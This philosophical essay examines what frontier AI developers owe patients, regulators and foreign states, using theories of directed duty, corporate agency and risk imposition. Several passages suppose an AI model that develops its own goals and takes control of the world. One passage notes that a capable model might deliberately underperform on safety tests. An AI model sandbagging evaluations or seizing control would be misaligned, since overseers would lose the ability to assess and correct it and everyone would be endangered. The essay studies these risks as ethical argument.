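# What AI Developers Owe the Public, Regulators and Other States

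## Who owes an obligation, and to whom

An AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models, not one that only builds products on them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and only a few companies train them. A developer's safety obligations are whatever it must do to keep its models from hurting people, whether morality, a statute or its own promises require it. Most of the people a frontier model could hurt have never dealt with its developer, and many live under governments that have little say over the developer's work. It is therefore not obvious to whom the developer answers, or for what.

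Suppose that some weeks before release, a developer finds that its new model can break into hospital systems in several countries without human help. The weakness is in software that the hospitals bought from another firm, and so far nobody has attacked them. The developer has a regulator at home, but the health ministry in one of the affected countries has never heard of the company. What does the developer owe the patients, the regulator and the ministry? It may owe them a warning, a delay, or only enough care not to make things worse. These duties may also conflict, since a warning to the ministry could leak and help criminals find the weakness.

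### Duties with an addressee

Many obligations are owed to someone in particular. The philosopher Brendan de Kenessey (2019) gives the example of a bystander with a life preserver, who has an obligation to a drowning person to throw it. Someone who stamps on a stranger's sandcastle for fun does wrong, and also wrongs the stranger. An obligation of this kind is called a directed duty. Anyone who breaks a directed duty wrongs the party they owe it to, and that party may demand that they keep it.

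The usual terms come from Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American legal theorist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee's claim to her wages and her employer's duty to pay them are the same relation. Hohfeld's scheme has three more parts. A person has a privilege to do something when she has no duty not to do it. She has a power when she can change her own or someone else's claims, duties and privileges, as a landowner does by inviting a guest onto his land. She has an immunity when others lack the power to change her claims, duties and privileges.

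All four parts apply to the hospital case. The patients may have a claim that the developer not make a break-in tool available to criminals. If the regulator granted a licence, it would be using a power, and the licence would give the developer a privilege to release the model, at least under the regulator's own rules. A patient abroad may have an immunity, if a regulator she never elected lacks the power to remove her claim.

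A person can have a claim against someone without a contract between them. In the encyclopedia's example, a child's claim against abuse holds against every other person, whatever anyone has agreed. So patients who are strangers to the developer can have claims against it, though someone still has to show that they do.

Harming someone is different from wronging them. Suppose the developer warns the hospitals, and the firm that sold them the faulty software loses half its customers. The warning has harmed the firm, but the developer has broken no duty to it. Now suppose the developer had promised to call the ministry within a day of any such finding, but let three weeks pass, and by luck nobody attacked in that time. No one was harmed, but the developer broke its promise to the ministry, so the ministry has a complaint of its own.

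In the American case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard pushed a passenger, who dropped a package of fireworks. The fireworks exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing far away on the platform. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, ruled for the railway because the guard could not have foreseen any danger to people where she stood, and so had broken no duty to her. The hospital patients have a stronger claim than Palsgraf did, because once the developer has the test result, it knows which class of people is in danger, even if it could not name any of them.

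In *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the Wharton School, argues that when a duty is breached, the person it was owed to is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and has the power to forgive. If he is right, a developer that settles with its regulator after endangering patients still owes the patients apology and redress. Jonker told Knowledge at Wharton that companies can owe duties to people who are not their customers, for example when a firm's recklessness endangers those who live around its operations, but that much depends on the circumstances.

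Theorists disagree about what makes someone the person to whom an obligation is owed. According to the will theory, a right gives its holder control over another's duty, so that she can insist on it or waive it. An unconscious hospital patient can't exercise that control, but it would be strange if she therefore lost her claim. According to the interest theory, a right exists to further its holder's interests. This can explain the patient's claim, but the theory needs a limit on whose interests count. Insurers and the hospitals' landlords also have an interest in the model being kept secure, and few people would say that the developer owes the landlords a duty to secure it.

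Some philosophers distrust the vocabulary of rights and directed duties. Laura Valentini objects that "claim right" runs together the powers to demand performance, to waive it and to enforce it, and would rather writers name the one they mean. Margaret Gilbert, replying to a critic in *Rights and Demands*, says that whether she denies the link between rights and directed duties depends on what she and the critic each mean by "directed duty". Valentini's advice is useful in the case of the hospitals. Patients plausibly have standing to demand that the developer not endanger them, but no single patient can waive that duty on behalf of the ward, and hardly any could enforce it against a company abroad.

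### Morality, law and a company's word

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no statute required the company to make. Moral duties, legal duties and voluntary commitments often overlap, but each can exist without the others.

De Kenessey's bystander has only a moral duty to rescue, because the bystander has promised nothing and the law in England and most American states does not require strangers to save someone from drowning. The developer may likewise have only a moral duty to warn hospitals abroad, if no statute requires it to warn them and it has never said it would.

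For a legal duty on its own, imagine that the home regulator wants every test report on paper as well as by e-mail. Nobody suffers if the paper copy comes late, and no one would have thought of sending it but for the rule. (Philosophers who believe in a general moral duty to obey the law would find a thin moral duty here too.)

A commitment can remain in place even when keeping it would be morally wrong. Suppose the developer has pledged to publish all its test results in full within thirty days. No law requires this, and full publication would reveal instructions for attacking hospitals. The pledge is still on the company's website, and the company should explain why it is not keeping it, but it has no moral duty to publish everything. Ordinarily, a pledge may well create a moral duty if it amounts to a promise.

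Turning a moral duty into law can also change who it is owed to. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, Jonker says that individuals hold each other to account under private law, such as contract and tort, whereas the state enforces criminal law, whose duties are owed to the community if they are owed to anyone. A law requiring developers to report dangerous findings may therefore give a legal claim to the regulator but not to the patients.

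### Whether a company can owe anything

Some philosophers conclude that only the people who work at a company can have duties, because the people have consciences and the company does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) quotes H. D. Lewis, who in 1948 called collective responsibility "barbarous", and R. S. Downie, who argued in 1969 that collectives make no moral choices and so have no moral faults.

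Peter French gave the classic argument in 1979 that a company acts intentionally and can answer for what it does. A company has what he called a corporate internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart that fixes who may decide what, and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's. A test report goes up through the chart, the directors vote, and many people's separate acts and motives become one corporate decision. One director may vote for release because she wants her bonus and another because he wants to go home, but the company's reason is whatever the procedure settled on, such as that the product is ready. French also pointed out that some descriptions, such as "disbanded", can only be true of a group. Critics reply that the chart seldom matches the way people in a company actually decide.

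Christian List and Philip Pettit start from general conditions for responsibility and then ask whether a group can meet them. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that a responsible entity must be able to make normative judgements about its choices and act on them, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and have the freedom and control to choose. A stampeding crowd does not meet these conditions. The developer in the hospital case has the information, because its own testers produced it, and it is free to delay. Whether it can make normative judgements depends on how its founders set it up. In some firms it is nobody's job to ask whether a release would be right, and List suggests that the law could keep such firms out of high-stakes work by refusing them a licence. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that corporations are fit to bear responsibility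 because they are conversable agents (roughly, agents with whom others can reason and deal), and all conversable agents are fit to bear it.

Both men had in mind the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found very bad safety standards at the operating company, yet the law held no one responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List accepts that individual blame sometimes falls short and that this is unwelcome, but he says it does not follow that a responsible company exists to make up the difference, since morality may just leave gaps.

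A puzzle about voting gives better support. List describes it in a court with three judges, but it could also arise in the developer's release committee. Suppose the committee's rule is to release the model only if the safeguards hold, the hospitals can repair their software in time, and the company can spot misuse.

| | Safeguards hold? | Repairs in time? | Can spot misuse? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
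| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member opposes release, but if the committee votes on each condition separately and then applies its rule, it releases the model. The procedure is a reasonable one, and List cites a general result that a group deciding democratically on logically connected questions cannot always follow the majority on each of them and remain consistent. If responsibility required a vote for the outcome, no member of this committee would be responsible for the release.

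The best objection comes from Alan Strudler (2023), who accepts in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency* that groups can be agents but denies that a large public corporation is one. At Volkswagen, his example, engineers directed by management built devices into diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Most employees did other work, such as fitting windscreens or serving lunch, and knew nothing about it. Strudler compares them to the crew of a ship seized by three pirates. The crew scrubs the deck while the pirates turn the ship south, and is not part of the agent that turned it. One could reply that the corporation is its management, but then blaming the corporation adds nothing to blaming the managers. Strudler thinks that responsibility lies with the leaders and that states should stop prosecuting corporations.

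Much therefore depends on how involved ordinary employees must be before an act counts as the company's. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) requires only that members acquiesce, intentionally but not always voluntarily, in the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or of a voice that the group constructs. A Volkswagen electrician meets that requirement, and Strudler could say that the pirates' crew does too.

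Strudler is persuasive against blaming a whole workforce, but less persuasive on who owes the patients a warning. Philosophers distinguish the backward-looking responsibility that goes with blame from a forward-looking kind, which concerns who should remedy a harm and prevent the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the metaphysical foundations of the forward-looking kind are less controversial. Warning, repair and compensation call for someone who controls the model, has the money, and will still be there when the present executives have left, and only the company meets all three conditions. The company's obligation also adds something to those of its executives, because no chief executive's savings would pay for the damage to a national hospital system.

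Companies can already be held legally liable for what their chatbots tell customers. In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Alexandra Frye recalls that Air Canada denied liability after its chatbot misinformed a passenger. The airline lost and was held liable for negligent misrepresentation.

Executives and engineers can still share responsibility with the company. List holds that people do so when they knowingly and voluntarily carry out the group's act, authorise it, or design the organisation that produces it. This could include the manager who ships the model, the directors who approve it, and the founders who set up the company without any means of stopping a release. He counts shareholders and even regulators among those who can authorise a group's act.

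"It would have happened without me" is a poor excuse here. No single vote changes the result of an election won by a wide margin, so if only people who made the difference were responsible, nobody would be. List proposes instead that a contribution counts if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. An engineer who knowingly switches off a safeguard therefore contributes, even if two colleagues were ready to do it in her place. The engineer who discovered the break-in ability and reported it has done at least part of what she ought, but the company does not meet its duty to the patients until someone with authority acts on her report.

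### When outsiders come within reach

Developers make a frontier model in stages that overlap considerably. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, first on huge quantities of text and then on tasks with feedback, some of which involve tools such as a web browser or a command line. During testing, staff and sometimes outside specialists measure what the model can do, including dangerous things. Employees also use the model inside the company to write software or run experiments, often with access to the company's own computers. The developer releases the model by selling access to customers or publishing the weights for anyone to download. It can later withdraw access it has sold, but it cannot recall weights that people have copied.

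Release puts the largest number of outsiders at risk, since anybody with an account can then try to misuse the model. But a model with tools acts on real computers well before that. Its developers may believe that a training or test environment is sealed when it is connected to the internet, and a model practising on a mock hospital's computers could end up in a real hospital's. Internal use also puts the model close to live passwords and networks. And anyone who steals the weights gets the model without the protections the developer meant to add for customers. In the invented case, then, the patients may be at risk even if the developer has not released the model.

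Frye writes mostly about companies that deploy AI. She says it is hard to tell who is accountable in these cases because developers, deployers, platforms and users all contribute to the result. Accountability is clearer before release, when one company controls both the model and the environment it runs in. Frye also borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, the things people know they do not know, and opaque ignorance, the things they cannot yet imagine. A developer that has never tested a model's hacking skill is in conscious ignorance about it, and can hardly claim to be surprised by it later. Frye follows the business ethicist Daryl Koehn in holding that judgement should be milder for harms that no reasonable person could have foreseen, but that duties to put things right remain.

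### The public, the regulator and the foreign state

The public, represented here by the patients, has the most obvious interest, which is staying alive and well. It includes people who use the model and people who have never heard of it, at home and abroad. Jonker adds an interest in recognition, meaning an interest in having others acknowledge that one's interests matter. A developer that never considered what its model might do to hospitals has denied the patients this recognition, even if no attack comes. Whether exposing them to the risk is also wrong in itself is a separate question.

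List argues that organised bodies such as regulators can hold rights, but only derivative ones, which rest on the good those rights do for people. On his account, a regulator does not matter for its own sake. Its interest is in being able to do its job, and for that it needs accurate information while there is still time to act. If the developer hides the test result, it fails both the regulator and the patients on whose behalf the regulator works. The same reasoning limits what the regulator can forgive. An official who accepts the report without reading it has perhaps given up the regulator's complaint, but it is hard to see how he could have given up the patients' complaint as well.

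The health ministry represents foreign states, whose position differs from a company's in ways that go beyond this case. Its interest is also derivative, since it has people to protect and hospitals to run. It wants to decide for itself whether to disconnect a system or keep it running while engineers repair it. Unlike the home regulator, it may have no authority to make the developer tell it anything. The two governments' interests may also differ. The developer's government might prefer to keep the flaw secret so that its intelligence services can use it, which would leave patients in the other country at risk in the meantime.

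## Exposing people to risk without their consent

Pedestrians seem to have a complaint against a drunk driver who passes them, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. Philosophers call what he did risk imposition, which means raising another person's chance of harm, whether or not harm follows. If the pedestrians' complaint is sound, the hospital patients may have a similar one against a developer that releases its break-in model, even if no criminal ever uses it against their hospital. But imposing a risk can't always be wrong, because everyone who drives a car or lights a fire puts other people in some danger. Anyone who makes this complaint against the developer has to explain how releasing the model differs from driving carefully.

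### The taxi at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with her two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to rise for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of a crash that kills all four of them. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. Altman also had to weigh a benefit against the chance that the model would be able and inclined to take control of the world, and might even kill everyone.

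Häggström sees three differences between the cases, and thinks all three give Altman a stronger obligation to hold back than the driver has. The passenger knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model. The stakes are also much larger with the model, since a useful product does far more good than saving five minutes, and a disaster could kill eight billion people rather than four. Finally, the driver asks permission, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking.

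He is clearly right about permission. Unknown odds are a reason for restraint only if there is some reason to fear they are bad. Larger stakes alone are not a reason for restraint, because the benefit grows along with the loss. If a model saved everyone in the world five minutes and put everyone at a 1% risk of death, the bargain would be as bad as the taxi driver's. It would be worse only if losing all of humanity at once is worse than losing the same number of people in separate cars. Many people think it is, since nobody would be left to carry on.

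The passengers will also get across the canal whatever they answer, so jumping would save them only five minutes. Similarly, if a developer could make its model safer by waiting, releasing it now benefits people only by giving it to them sooner.

Häggström does not number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk unless they consent or there is a justification they could accept.
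2. Releasing a frontier model exposes people all over the world to a serious risk.
3. Those people have not consented.
4. The developer has no justification that they could all accept.
5. So the developer wrongs those people by releasing the model.

Häggström argues that the risk is serious because companies could fairly soon build machines far better than people at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and such a machine may develop goals of its own unless its makers prevent it. He accepts that the timing is open to reasonable debate. Readers who don't believe in the danger of extinction can apply the rest of the argument to a smaller danger, such as the hospital case. There, a criminal with an account could cause the harm using a model that has no goals of its own.

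GPT-5 came out that month and no such catastrophe followed, but this does not show that releasing it was right. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. She decides not to reinforce it, and it holds. Few people would say that this made her decision right. If only the outcome counted, nobody could know the right choice when they had to make it.

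### Eight thousand expected deaths

Suppose a release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Häggström multiplies this by the eight billion people alive and gets 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. The expected number is an average. If a million planets with Earth's population each took this risk, about one would lose everyone, which works out to 8,000 deaths per planet.

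Häggström does not treat the figure of 8,000 expected deaths as decisive, because multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss can lead to absurd results, as in Pascal's Wager, where any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every ordinary cost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that 10<sup>16</sup> people might yet live on Earth, on what Häggström calls conservative assumptions. If those lives count, a one-in-a-million risk amounts to ten billion expected deaths. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume that people settle other galaxies or live on as software, give trillions of expected deaths even at a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup>. Häggström points out that crossing the street probably has a greater chance than 10<sup>-30</sup> of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war, so anyone who took the calculation literally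 could never leave the house. He therefore gives the 8,000 deaths very serious weight, but he won't say on that ground alone that the risk is forbidden, or how large a benefit would justify it.

Hansson doubts expected values for a different reason. If a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, making them compulsory will save about a hundred people a year, because luck evens out over thousands of accidents. We can't rely on that in a single decision about a rare event. Hansson says that even if everyone always maximised expected value, good luck in other decisions would not balance out a nuclear war, and the same is true of human extinction.

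This should not reassure developers much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, critics also fault expected-value reasoning for leaving no room for extra caution about large disasters. A person might prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, even though the first option has twice the expected deaths. Someone with that preference would think the 8,000 figure understates how bad the gamble is.

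### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?* (2023), defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He put his own at perhaps as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the probability of extinction below which a person would not consider the danger reason enough to halt AI development.

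Some readers mistook the 2% for a forecast. Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI that year, did give a forecast in a second post, and it happened to be the same number. He estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and about the same or a higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

A Faust parameter describes one person's appetite for risk. A developer that acts on its chief executive's parameter also risks the lives of other people, whose own parameter may be zero.

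Häggström also warns against applying the 2% figure to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every rival's models. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of catastrophe over *n* releases is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 18% after ten releases, 33% after twenty and just over 50% after 35. Five companies with three releases a year each would reach 35 releases in less than two and a half years. Keeping the total risk over those 35 releases to 2% would mean limiting the risk of each to about 0.06%.

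The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) distinguishes chances, which are facts about the world, from credences, which measure how confident someone is. The 2% could be a credence about a single fact, namely whether models built with present methods ever turn on people. If they never do, a hundred releases are as safe as one, and each uneventful release is some evidence that they never do. But later models are more capable, so the risk could grow with each one. Häggström's remark that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive therefore holds only if each release adds an independent 2% risk. Still, a rule that allows 2% per release would permit that accumulation, so any sensible limit has to cover the whole series.

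### Why nobody can ask everyone

In medicine, a doctor explains the dangers of an operation and the patient may refuse it. Häggström argues that this requirement of informed consent does not carry over to Altman risking other people's lives, although he finds it plausible at first sight that it would. If everyone affected by a project could veto it, almost any large project would stop, along with the technical progress that has made people richer. Without a veto, some people will face the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström quotes Hansson's view that calling this arrangement informed consent would be wrong, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

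Everyday activities raise the same difficulty as large engineering projects. Hansson observes that if consent were always necessary, everyone could block everyone else. You could forbid me to drive in your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal because the smoke is bad for my lungs.

Customers who agree to a developer's terms accept, at most, risks to themselves. Aaronson noted in February 2023 that a hundred million people had signed up to ChatGPT, but none of them could consent on behalf of a neighbour who had not signed up.

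Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, raises the same problem, and Häggström thinks it may be the closest comparison in the literature. If one group of countries sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, a farmer elsewhere who worried about losing rain could not opt out. Nobody could opt out of a catastrophe that killed everyone, either. People have more choice about smaller dangers if they learn of them in time. For instance, a hospital that hears of the break-in tool can disconnect its records system.

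The Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, exposed everyone to a risk that almost nobody knew about. Before the test in July 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, though most thought it would not. Three of them studied the question. Their report, dated 1946, found ignition very unlikely, but they wrote at the end that the state of the evidence "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the project's leaders went ahead with the test without knowing this.

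Häggström sees a similar attitude in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The report, released with the model, judged GPT-4 "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research. The comparison is fair, but the physicists were asking about a fixed fact of nature, which better calculation could settle for good, whereas a developer has to ask its question again about each new model.

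Some philosophers appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they chose fairly. In John Rawls's version, people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it, and they make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi instead gave them an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would maximise expected utility. Harsanyi's choosers would again have to weigh 8,000 expected deaths against the benefits. Rawls's choosers would refuse the release if that made them safe from extinction, but a nuclear war could still kill everyone, so the worst case may be the same whether or not they refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that such thought experiments add little to the appraisal of real risks.

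Developers cannot get consent from everyone they put at risk, so Häggström concludes that they would need democratic approval instead. Without that consent, they still need a justification that the people at risk could accept, which is the other half of the first premise.

### Fair exchanges of risk

Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself violates them. Setting a minimum probability would let people drive despite the small risk to others, but Nozick thought rights theorists could not defend one, since they hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Hansson starts instead from a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others, meaning a right that other considerations can override. He calls the question of when they override it the exemption problem.

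They do not do so merely because the total benefit exceeds the total risk. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the manager sends the repairman and ten if the manager releases the gas. Hansson claims only that a rational manager could refuse to treat the repairman so unfairly, not that the manager must release the gas.

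If people could be put at risk only for a greater benefit to themselves, nearly all traffic would have to stop, because most drivers do nothing for the pedestrians they endanger. But a pedestrian may gain from a practice that allows everyone, including her, to drive. The risks and benefits exchanged need not be of the same kind. One factory pollutes your town to make a product you never use, while a distant factory pollutes another town to make one you do. Over many such exchanges, everyone can gain more than they lose.

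Hansson also requires fairness. If one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be alone, everyone gains something, but the arrangement is unjust. His final rule is that nobody should face a risk unless it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that leaves them better off.

A developer can argue that frontier models belong to such a system, since societies have long let inventors proceed without asking everybody, and most people live longer and better as a result. But the exchange runs mostly one way. A global catastrophe would kill a farmer who has never been online as surely as the developer's largest shareholder, yet the shareholder gets far more of the profit, and the farmer does nothing that puts the company at comparable risk. Drivers, by contrast, have to pass a test and carry insurance. A practice of exchanging risks can also make up for its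 losses only if it survives them. Hansson's rule might therefore permit a model that makes ordinary fraud a little easier, if its benefits spread widely, but rule out one with a real chance of killing everybody.

### What each person could object to

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism gives a more exact test of what people could accept. An act is permissible only if it follows from a principle no one can reasonably reject. Roughly, one compares the strongest complaint any single person has against the act with the strongest complaint anyone has against the alternatives. Small complaints from many people are not added together. In an example of Scanlon's that Steuwer discusses, a man in a television transmitter room is suffering painful electric shocks, and his rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. They should interrupt the match however many millions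 of people are watching.

Contractualists disagree about how to apply the test to risks. On the *ex ante* view, each person's complaint depends on her prospects before the act, so a small risk of death gives her only a small complaint. On the *ex post* view, it depends on how people will end up, so whoever dies has a complaint about dying. Johann Frick defends the ex ante view, partly through a case in which a million children in mortal danger are to be vaccinated. One vaccine gives every child better prospects than any other, although it will fail in a few, who will die. Each child has reason to want it before anyone knows which children those are. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger argues against Frick that contractualists should adopt an amended ex post view.

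*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents a dilemma for contractualism. If people can complain about actual outcomes, most public policy becomes hard to justify, since almost any large programme leaves somebody worse off. If they can complain only about expected outcomes, contractualism starts to look like the cost-benefit analysis it was supposed to replace.

Steuwer tests the two views with a case in which a comet threatens millions of people. The government can either deal with it in a way that makes a Florida man, Bob Johnson, lose his leg, or expose each of forty million Californians to a one in forty million chance of death. In one version, a roulette wheel is sure to kill exactly one Californian. In another, a separate gun is pointed at each Californian, and the chance that at least one goes off is 63%. Steuwer, who defends a form of the ex ante view, would allow the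 government to spin the wheel and spare Johnson's leg, because each Californian faces only a tiny risk. The ex post view favors sacrificing the leg, because the wheel is certain to kill someone and a death is worse than a lost leg.

A global catastrophe follows neither pattern, because everyone would live or die together. Compare eight billion separate risks of one in a million with a single shared risk of the same size:

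| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | One in a million | One in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 99.9999% |
| Chance that everybody dies | Practically zero | One in a million |
| Most likely result | About 8,000 people die | Nobody dies |

If each person faced a separate risk, the death toll would almost certainly fall between 7,700 and 8,300. The law of large numbers makes the total predictable, as it does with seat belts, so the developer would know that it was going to kill thousands of people. If everyone shared a single risk, the developer would probably kill no one.

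On the ex ante view the two cases look the same, since each person's prospects are the same. The ex post view does distinguish them, but in an unexpected direction. With separate risks, thousands of people are sure to die, and their complaints count in full. With the shared risk nobody is sure to die. Steuwer suggests that ex post theorists should then discount even the worst-off person's complaint by the improbability of harm, which here makes it a one-in-a-million complaint. The ex post view would therefore be easier on a gamble with the whole of humanity than on the same danger spread about. (An ex post theorist could hardly save the day by ignoring discounted complaints altogether and counting only certain harms. Steuwer replies that if a coin toss decides which of two people gets hurt, it can't matter morally that the coin might land on its edge and spare them both.)

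That is hard to believe, and there are at least two ways to avoid the conclusion. The first is to count what else people would lose in the shared catastrophe. A woman would lose her children and everything she had worked for as well as her life, so her complaint is stronger than a complaint about her death alone. This still compares one person's complaint with another's. The second is to let serious complaints add up. Tomi Francis argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people rather than save a few from certain harm of the same kind. If he is right, eight billion complaints about a small chance of death, unlike the football viewers' complaints, can add up to a strong objection.

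### Benefits, low estimates and ordinary risks

Developers can answer that their models will also save lives. About sixty million people die each year. If a model helped medical researchers prevent one in five thousand of those deaths in a single year, it would save 12,000 people, more than the 8,000 expected deaths. And if the medicines reached everybody, each person's chance of dying would fall by more than the release had raised it. Frick's view would then support the release, and Hansson's would too if people shared the gains fairly. Caution can also do harm. Aaronson argues that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but instead led it to burn more fossil fuel.

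This is a good reply when the risk is one in a million, but at 2% the expected deaths come to 160 million, more than two years' worth of deaths from all causes. The comparison should also count only the lives that would be lost by releasing the model six months later with better safeguards. That number could be large for a medical breakthrough, but it is probably close to zero for a slightly better office assistant.

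Much also depends on the kind of benefit and who gets it. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, thinks it right to drive a badly injured person to hospital a little faster than usual, at slightly more risk to pedestrians, but not to do so just to increase somebody's pleasure. A cure for a disease is like the drive to hospital, while the answers to humanity's greatest questions, which Aaronson had in mind when he named his 2%, look more like the pleasure. Knutsson adds that imposing a risk is worse when the victims have not consented, when others get the benefit, and when the person who decides is the one who profits. Developers' executives would also die in a global catastrophe, but so would the taxi driver.

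Others deny that the risk is serious. Häggström judges the present risk to be in double-digit percentages, and reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, has put it at 10 to 25%. Aaronson's 2023 figure was far lower. Häggström agrees that nobody would need to worry if the risk were 10<sup>-30</sup>. This reply would therefore defeat the argument if its supporters could back it up, but none of these estimates comes from a method that an outsider could check.

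Hansson says that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk. Suppose a developer tells you that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. You think there is a 1% chance that its method is badly wrong, and that if it is, the true risk is 1%. Your estimate should then be about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the developer's, and almost all of it comes from your doubt about the method.

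Everyone imposes some ordinary risks on others. When people ask who gave OpenAI and Google the right to release these models, Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. He suggested that fear should not outweigh wonder until some concrete harm reached at least 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. That is a reasonable policy for products whose dangers first appear in small accidents. Cars killed people a few at a time, so governments could respond with speed limits and seat belts. Break-ins at hospitals might give the same kind of warning. A catastrophe that struck everyone at once might come without such a warning and leave no chance to regulate later models.

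### Who has to prove what

Scientists put the burden of proof on whoever claims that something exists. Hansson thinks this is right for science but not for decisions about danger, because it would be irrational to ignore every early sign of harm that fell short of full proof. He gives the example of a man who has checked a revolver and knows it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, the man can sensibly say no, because more now depends on his being right. Similarly, an engineer's belief that a model is harmless may be good enough for planning next month's work but not for releasing the model.

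The precautionary principle is a similar idea in law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it holds that authorities may, and often should, take measures against a danger to health or the environment when there is good scientific reason to suspect it but no conclusive proof. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) applies the principle to artificial general intelligence, and criticizes safety research for assuming that someone should build such systems. Its argument is based on evolution, particularly on doubts about whether general intelligence helps a species survive. Those doubts may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build these systems, but they are little help in judging a particular model.

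Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. He thinks they have failed to do so, and that their tests could not have shown it. No finite set of tests covers every situation in which a model will be used, a capable model might deliberately do badly on them, and running the tests already requires letting staff use the model.

Even if a model is honest, showing that it rarely fails takes many trials. To be 95% confident that something goes wrong less than once in a thousand uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For less than once in a million, she needs about three million. In both cases, the trials must resemble real use. Toxicologists have a similar problem. Hansson estimates that even the most sensitive studies can miss an added lifetime risk of death of about 1 in 100, while the usual proposals for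 a negligible risk are 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.

A developer should have to give evidence that its model is safe, and the worse the possible harm, the more evidence it should give. It chose to create the risk, knows more about the model than anyone else, and stands to profit. It could fairly object to a demand for proof, which nobody can meet. The builders of the first railways could not have proved them safe either. Critics should have to offer more than a story in which something terrible happens, since people can tell such stories about any invention.

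### If the risk is very small

Suppose independent experts examine a model and agree that the chance of catastrophe is about one in a million and that most people will benefit from its release. The developer may then be justified in releasing it. But Hansson holds that a person's right not to be put at risk remains even when something overrides it, so the developer still owes something to the people it puts at risk.

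A developer owes the people it puts at risk any precaution that takes little time or money. If another week of testing would halve a one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people, it would avert 4,000 expected deaths. The week would be well spent even if the true figure were much lower. The developer also has to keep looking for signs that it underestimated the risk, and be ready to withdraw the model if it finds them. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing the weights, since they cannot be recalled. The developer should also add the model's risk to the risks from its earlier models and its competitors' models. At one in a million per release, it would take about 693,000 independent releases for the chance of catastrophe to reach one half, so many releases at that level of risk could be acceptable, but not many at one in a thousand.

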